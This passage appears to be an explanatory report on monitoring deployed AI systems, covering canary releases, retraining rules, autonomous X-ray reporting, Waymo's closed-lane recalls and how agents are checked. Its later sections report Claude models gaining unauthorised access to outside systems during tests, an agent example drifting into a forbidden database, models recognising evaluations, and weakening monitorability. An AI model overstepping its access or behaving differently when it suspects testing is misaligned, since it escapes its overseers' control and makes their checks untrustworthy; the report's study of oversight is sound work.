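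In another test, a model that predicted who had public health insurance lost 13.7 points of accuracy when it was applied in Louisiana instead of Nebraska. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73, while updating it only for the group and inputs that SHIFT had found raised it to 0.75. The general retraining also harmed one group. The AUROC for that group was 0.42 after the general retraining and 0.66 after the targeted update, though both figures are very uncertain.

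These shifts were between places, not over time, so we don't yet know how soon SHIFT would find a decline in a running system. It also needs thousands of labels, and the simulations ignored groups smaller than 5% of cases, which would exclude the fault in 1% of requests. Small groups are a problem for any such test. In *KAISEN*, error rates differed by about 11 percentage points between age groups, but the difference was not significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 positive cases, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 33 points. *KAISEN* therefore recommends reporting the smallest detectable difference beside every result.

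### Comparing a new version with the old one

A company that is releasing a new version can run both versions at once instead of comparing results before and after.

In shadow running, the new version receives real requests but nobody sees its answers. The silent runs of the mammography and sepsis models worked this way. Shadow running catches crashes, badly formatted outputs and sudden changes in how often a model raises an alarm, without risk to users. It can also find local faults with far fewer cases, because both versions handle the same cases. If two versions agree except that the new one fails on an extra 0.3% of requests, about 2,600 labelled cases are enough to detect the difference, whereas comparing two separate groups would take 279,000 cases in each. The reduction is smaller for chatbots, because their answers vary from one run to the next even when the model hasn't changed.

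Shadow running misses faults that depend on how users react to the new version's answers. In a long conversation, the user replies to the old version's answers, so the new version never has to continue from its own, and faults that build up over many turns can go undetected.

In the next stage, called a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. This requires a way to reach only some users, a way to evaluate the new version, and a release process that uses the evaluation, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* reports that a release to 1% of users can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra delay of 200 milliseconds, but is too small to reveal subtle changes in quality.

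A service with a million requests a day might send 10,000 of them to a new version in a canary release. Detecting a rise in crashes from 0.1% to 0.5% would take about 2,900 requests to each version, or roughly seven hours. Detecting a 0.3-point fall in quality would take four weeks, even if someone scored every answer. Canary releases usually last only hours or days, so they would usually miss such a fall. They also tend to miss faults that appear only under unusual conditions, such as when a session is left idle.

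There is little evidence of how much harm canary releases prevent. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation company Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. Davidovich worked at Waze.

An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions, usually involves more people and runs for longer. It can detect modest changes in anything the company measures, including how people respond. Uber calculated that it needed about 18,000 users, across both versions, to be 90% confident that a measure averaging about 0.8 had not fallen by more than 3%. An A/B test can't detect problems that its measures leave out, which is how OpenAI's test missed a model's sycophancy. Harm to a small group can also be hidden in the average.

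Companies that check these comparisons continuously need the same protection against false alarms that a weekly chart needs. At Uber, a sequential test that treated every session as independent gave false alarms just over 30% of the time. Sessions from the same user resemble each other, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred from different users. When the test accounted for this similarity, the false alarm rate dropped to 5%.

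All three methods compare versions, so they can't detect a fault that affects both, such as an error in the software that distributes requests or a change in the outside world. Repeating a fixed set of tasks on the live service helps detect such software errors. Because the tasks stay the same, a fall in the score suggests a change in the system rather than in its users, and the check keeps working long after a release. But fixed tasks can't reveal drift in what users ask. The check is also poor at detecting faults that affect few requests. If a company runs 100 tasks a day and a fault lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points on 1% of requests, the company would expect about one extra failure every three days.

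Rollback means returning to the old version, which *Canary Release* describes as simply rerouting users. Rollback repairs a software regression quickly, even before anyone knows the cause, and Uber built a system that does it automatically. A fault that disappears after a rollback probably came from the release. But rollback can't undo damage already saved in users' work or in training data, and it doesn't fix drift, because the old version runs under the same changed conditions. A rollback can also remove protection. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that switching off an AI judge that blocks unsafe outputs may leave nothing in its place, and recommends verifying the fallback before release.

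### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

When the world has changed, the usual remedy is retraining. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found that retraining on a fixed schedule often did better than waiting for an alarm. The study simulated 3,933 runs in which a simple linear model could retrain only a limited number of times, usually 5, 10 or 20. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other, ADWIN, went off when recent errors differed significantly from earlier ones. In the synthetic data, the drift began halfway through, and the table gives the accuracy after that point for models that were not updated between retrainings.

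| When the model retrained | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Drift that alternated between two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detected a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The threshold alarm wasted retrainings on chance variation. With short training times, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. ADWIN often missed gradual drift. The alarms did better than the schedule only when the drift alternated, and that advantage could be due to chance.

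This result partly reflects a badly set alarm, though. The alarm went off when the error rate over the latest 200 cases exceeded 27%, and the normal rate was 23.8%. Over 200 cases the rate has a standard deviation of 3 points, so chance alone would put it above the threshold about one time in seven. When training took longer, accuracy after a sudden drift rose by 22 points, and many false starts were prevented because the model could not start another retraining until the current one finished. A CUSUM chart with a well-chosen threshold might have competed with the schedule, but Dasari did not test one.

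*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), which describes a monitoring product, reports the opposite result. In its small synthetic experiment, retraining in response to errors gave lower error for the same number of retrainings. Neither rule is better in general. Retraining in response to an alarm works better when drift comes at irregular times and labels are prompt and plentiful enough to detect it.

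In Dasari's runs, the choice of retraining rule made no difference if the model made a small update after every case. Accuracy on the synthetic data was then about 77% under every rule, including never retraining in full. But each label arrived immediately after its prediction. Dasari expects the alarms to do worse when labels are delayed, and small updates would also fall behind.

If retraining is scheduled every 500 cases but 520 cases arrive in the time it takes to train and deploy a new model, the system skips every second retraining.

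Neither a schedule nor a drift alarm considers whether retraining is worth its cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express that cost as

α = c / (e × N)

where c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one mistake and N the number of predictions in each period. If retraining costs $20,000, a mistake costs $10 and the model makes 100,000 predictions a month, α is 0.02. Retraining then pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by more than 2 points for one month, or by more than half a point for four.

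One paper's method forecasts the errors of the old model and of possible new ones, and retrains if that should lower the total cost. In the paper's tests over a range of costs, it had the lowest total on six of seven datasets. On electricity prices, the ideal number of retrainings was about six when retraining was cheap and none when it was expensive. A standard ADWIN alarm triggered one retraining on average in both cases. The forecasting method averaged 2.5 when retraining was cheap, which was still too few, and 0.1 when it was expensive.

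Real drift can also be irrelevant to the cases a model handles. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a house-price model. If prices have changed for studio flats but not for mansions, and customers ask only about mansions, retraining gains almost nothing.

Recalibration, which only maps the model's scores to new probabilities, may be enough. Feng and colleagues point out that it needs less data than full retraining and is less likely to fit noise. Hospitals collect labels slowly, so such simple updates often work well there.

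Someone has to check the new data before any update. If Uber had retrained its fare models while its records were incomplete, the models would have learned from the faulty fares and been wrong again once Uber repaired the app.

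## What would it take to monitor systems that act on their own?

A sepsis score produces one number per patient, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do about it. An agent is a system that uses a language model and tools, such as a web browser or a company database, to complete a task in many steps, making many of the decisions itself. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one that helps clinicians get insurers to approve a treatment. It looks up the patient's cover, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks.

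Most checks used on risk scores work poorly on systems that act on their own. Drift alarms compare this month's inputs with last month's, which works if the inputs are of the same kind, but an agent partly chooses its own inputs. If it opens a different document at its third step, everything it reads afterwards may differ too, even though the incoming requests have not changed.

Calculating an error rate requires a label for each output. The insurance agent might quote the wrong test result in an application that the insurer approves anyway, and the label "approved" would hide the mistake. If the insurer rejects the application, someone still has to work out which step went wrong. Operators also learn of mistakes late, because such agents get feedback only through consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients.

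People can complain only about results they see, and they may see only the last of an agent's many steps. A baseline is useful only while the system stays the same. An agent consists of a model, its instructions, its tools and the software that connects them. If each of these four parts changes once a month, the agent changes about every eight days. Rao and colleagues think the established tools for monitoring software and machine learning cover only a small part of what advanced systems need.

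### X-rays that no radiologist reads

Removing only the human reader causes problems even when a model has a single narrow job. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses letting an AI issue the report itself whenever it classifies a chest X-ray as normal. One company, Oxipit, has European approval for a product that does this. UK rules still require a human to sign off every report, so hospitals there can't yet use it this way.

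When a radiologist reads every X-ray, hospitals can check the AI by auditing the cases where the two disagree. Once nobody reads the X-rays the AI calls normal, those X-rays produce no disagreements to audit. The hospital may discover a missed tumour only when the patient returns with symptoms and someone looks up the old X-ray. Nash and colleagues doubt that hospitals can rely on staff to report such cases, because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal.

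The selection has to be large. In the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, AI found more than 99% of abnormal X-rays at thresholds where it recognised only 28 to 67% of normal ones. Suppose a group of hospitals takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 4,000 are abnormal, and its AI has 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity. The AI reports 3,040 X-rays as normal, and 40 of those reports are wrong. If its sensitivity drops to 98%, it reports 3,080 as normal, and 80 are wrong. The share of X-rays reported as normal rises from 30.4% to 30.8%, which nobody would notice.

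To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the hospitals need about 1,800 re-read X-rays from before it and another 1,800 from after it.

| Share of "normal" X-rays re-read | Re-read per month | Time to collect 1,800 | Additional missed cases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 150 | 12 months | About 480 |
| 30% | About 920 | 2 months | About 80 |

The faster check gives back almost a third of the reading time that the AI was supposed to save.

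The selection must also be random. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, clinicians could ask a radiologist to review any X-ray, but they would mostly ask about reports they already doubted, so those reviews could not give the overall rate of misses. It would be best to mix the re-reads into the radiologists' ordinary list without marking them, since a radiologist who knows that the AI called an X-ray normal may look less carefully. This might also help radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like, which Nash and colleagues worry they will gradually lose if they see only abnormal X-rays. Losing it would make them worse at checking the AI.

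The hospitals would first have to agree on what "normal" means. Some studies count minor findings as normal and others do not, and the definition affects the results, as it did for sepsis.

### Driverless cars and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis have no driver to notice mistakes, though passengers, police and road workers may. In November 2026, Fortune reported on Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But that same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

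Car companies have to report safety defects to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the history of this fault is unusually well documented. Waymo's account of the spring is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe Waymo's filing about the autumn.

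| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates every car's software, and freeway rides resume from 25 June |
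| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's ban takes effect |

(One date is in dispute. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, puts the last three entries on 5 November, before the update. The filing's date fits better with KQED's report of 17 November, which places them in the previous week.)

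Waymo's filing does not record who first noticed the entries in the spring. The company's safety committee met within a day of the larger clusters in April and May, but nine days after the single entry on 11 April. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified the regulators itself. But some of these events would have been hard for outsiders to miss. Wilkins mentions a couple whose taxi sped through a construction zone in May while police chased it. In November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A video of that incident circulated widely before the ban became public.

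Detection seems to have taken days at most. The repairs were the weak point, since more entries followed each of Waymo's three rounds of corrections.

The problem with closed lanes did not show up in the crash figures, because these lanes make up a tiny share of miles driven and none of the entries in October and November led to a collision. The 82% is therefore compatible with the ban. It is unclear whether the cars got worse at handling closures between spring and autumn. There were 13 known entries in April and May and 11 in October and November, but nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly, and Waymo may have been driving more on freeways.

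Waymo's own monitoring did better with an earlier fault, a clear software regression. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then treated themselves as an obstacle to it and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), field monitoring identified the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the wide release. Engineers traced the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. The repair reached the last cars on 17 November, by which time Waymo had received 12 citations related to the fault, though no one was hit.

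Waymo was looking at the rate of one event here, cars passing a stopped school bus. An operator can track rates only for events it has thought to define.

### How companies check their agents

Most companies that used agents in 2025 had people supervise them closely. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had one in use or in a pilot. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Many could do little damage on their own. For example, one that investigates outages can write a report for an engineer but can't change the running system.

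In the same survey, 74% of respondents said that people checked their agent's results, 52% said a language model graded them and 42% said they used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered the question, so each figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring the agent in use. An agent's code is easier to check, because programmers can compile it and run tests on it, which gives them something close to a label within minutes.

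Having a person approve every few steps solves much of the monitoring problem, but only for short tasks. A task of 1,000 steps, with one approval every ten steps, would interrupt someone 100 times. The survey's 68% is also probably too high for agents in use today. The survey is a year old and reached people largely through the researchers' own networks. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, describes agents as working through long tasks with growing autonomy.

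Pan and colleagues also found that some teams keep an old model running alongside its replacement, because an upgrade can break an agent whose instructions engineers had tuned to the old model. The agent can get worse even when the new model has better test scores.

### Getting worse within one task

An agent may also do worse towards the end of a long task than at the start. Part of this is because the risk of failure compounds with each step, even if the agent is as reliable at the last step as at the first. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failed step spoils the task, then 90% of ten-step tasks succeed, 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks.

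Goal drift is a different problem, in which the agent gradually departs from its task. For example, an agent told to fix a fault without touching the customer database may start editing the database after hours of failed attempts. With goal drift, the chance of a mistake at each step rises as the task goes on, so an operator has to look at errors per step as well as completed tasks.

Even that comparison can mislead, because only unfinished tasks reach step 500, and those tend to be the hard ones. Later steps would therefore contain more errors even if the agent had not changed. Giving the agent the same small job early in some runs and late in others would be a fairer test.

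The evidence from agents in ordinary use does not distinguish between these explanations. Teams told Pan and colleagues that mistakes became more common as tasks became more complex, which would happen with or without goal drift. The fault that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning made it more forgetful as a session went on, but the fault was in the software around the model.

### How many runs would someone have to read?

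Suppose a serious failure occurs in a share p of an agent's runs. The chance of finding none in n randomly chosen runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To rule out a serious failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, someone has to read 30,000 runs and find no serious failures. At ten minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If the service handles a million tasks a day, a rate just below that would still mean about 100 serious failures a day.

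The real requirement is usually higher. If one failure appears in the 30,000 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 6,300. If reviewers miss half of the failures they read, they need twice as many runs. Ten minutes is also a short time to check a task that took an agent several hours.

The formula assumes the runs are independent, but agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Waymo's 13 entries in the spring fell on just three dates. If 30,000 runs come from 3,000 customers who each repeat one task ten times, they may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent runs, which would rule out only rates of 1 in 1,000 or higher.

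None of Waymo's 11 incidents in October and November involved a collision, but the same calculation shows that this is weak evidence that collisions are rare. Under the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few events, the record is consistent with a collision in up to 24% of entries.

Operators can do better by choosing which runs to read. Suppose 1% of runs involve a payment, and a mistake there would be costly. A random sample of 30,000 runs would include about 300 payments, and finding no failures among them would rule out only a payment failure rate of 1% or more. Reading 3,000 runs with payments would take a tenth of the time and, if none had failed, rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more. Similarly, checking every drive past a construction site would have revealed the closed-lane problem without a random sample. But this approach requires the operator to know in advance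 which runs are risky.

### Can another model do the reading?

Companies now commonly use one language model to monitor another. According to UK AISI, the monitor typically reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them.

Suppose such a grader catches 90% of serious failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs. Among a million runs with 100 serious failures, it would flag 90 of the failures and about 10,000 good runs, so fewer than one flagged run in 100 would be a real failure. At ten minutes per run, people would need about 1,700 hours to read the flagged runs, compared with 167,000 hours to read all million.

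The ten missed failures are among 990,000 runs that nobody reads, so a random sample would have to be enormous to find them. An operator can instead insert runs with known failures and count how many the grader catches, but this tests only the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

A small change in the grader can also shift the estimated failure rate by more than the true rate itself. If an update raises the grader's false-flag rate from 1% to 1.1%, the grader wrongly flags about 1,000 more runs per million. An operator who does not know about the change and corrects for the old rate would estimate 12 failures per 10,000 runs when there is still only one. To guard against this, operators can keep a set of runs that people have already judged and rerun the grader on them after every update. That set goes out of date as the agent's work changes, so people have to keep adding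 to it.

Among the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, all those using such graders combined them with human review. In two of these systems, the grader also scores its own confidence, and experts read the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Nash and colleagues propose the same remedy for X-rays.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that automated review can cover a very large number of transcripts and still miss an incident. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during some of the company's security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. The scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set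 of transcripts. Anthropic found that set in August, and it contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone undetected for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to do the same review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four known ones 5% of the time.

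Reading transcripts afterwards also can't take back an email or a payment. After agents in one of its tests acted against real people, UK AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had added monitoring that works while a test is running (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Such monitoring has to be much more accurate if every alarm stops the agent. With an average of one false alarm per 1,000 steps, it would needlessly interrupt 63% of 1,000-step tasks.

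### Logs, versions and shared incidents

All these checks need records of what the agent did, and those records are often private. An operator can have software read them and pass on only summaries, as the British hospitals did with their X-ray monitoring. To protect individuals, the software may leave out any pattern that occurs in only a few conversations. Suppose it reports only patterns found in at least 1,000 conversations, and the service handles a million a day. A fault in 1 in 10,000 conversations would then occur about 100 times a day, and the software would report it only if it added up the counts over ten days or more. One workable compromise is to give staff the counts and let them open individual records only when a count rises and the customer agrees.

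Operators also have to keep their records for a long time. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, as the platform in the hospital trial did with its monitoring data, the record of the January incident would have been gone long before anyone looked for it.

Each record should include the versions of the model, instructions, tools and agent permissions in use. Waymo could tell NHTSA which 3,067 cars had the faulty school-bus software because it owns them all and knows what is installed on each. A company that rents its model may not know when the provider changes it.

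Sharing incident records would help operators who each have too few runs to measure rare failures. Ten operators with 3,000 clean runs each could together rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, while each alone could rule out only 1 in 1,000. This works only if they run the same system on similar tasks and all report their failures, and companies have little incentive to report. Waymo's filings give dates, causes and repairs because the law requires it to disclose them, and no one could have reconstructed the history of the closed lanes from the company's crash statistics.

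### Tests that the model recognises

A company that finds monitoring in use too difficult might prefer to rely on tests before release, which predict behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. UK AISI found that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

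A model that suspects a test does not necessarily act differently, but the possibility that it does makes clean results weaker evidence. After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 runs resemble ordinary use in this respect, and those 40 rule out only failure rates above about 7%. They are also not a random selection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

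Monitoring during deployment would have to fill this gap, and it may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening in new models, some faster than the researchers expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

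### What outsiders can check

Outside reviewers can judge whether a company's monitoring is as good as the company believes, but their judgement depends heavily on what they are allowed to see. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's risk report under quite different terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to its safeguards or training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker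 than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither, and METR made only small changes after the company's comments. Still, a reader who sees only published reviews can't know whether a company has blocked others.

Anthropic also shared extensive nonpublic data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

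Giving outsiders access can help even before they read anything. Anthropic was assembling material to share with METR when it found the transcripts that its first scan had missed.
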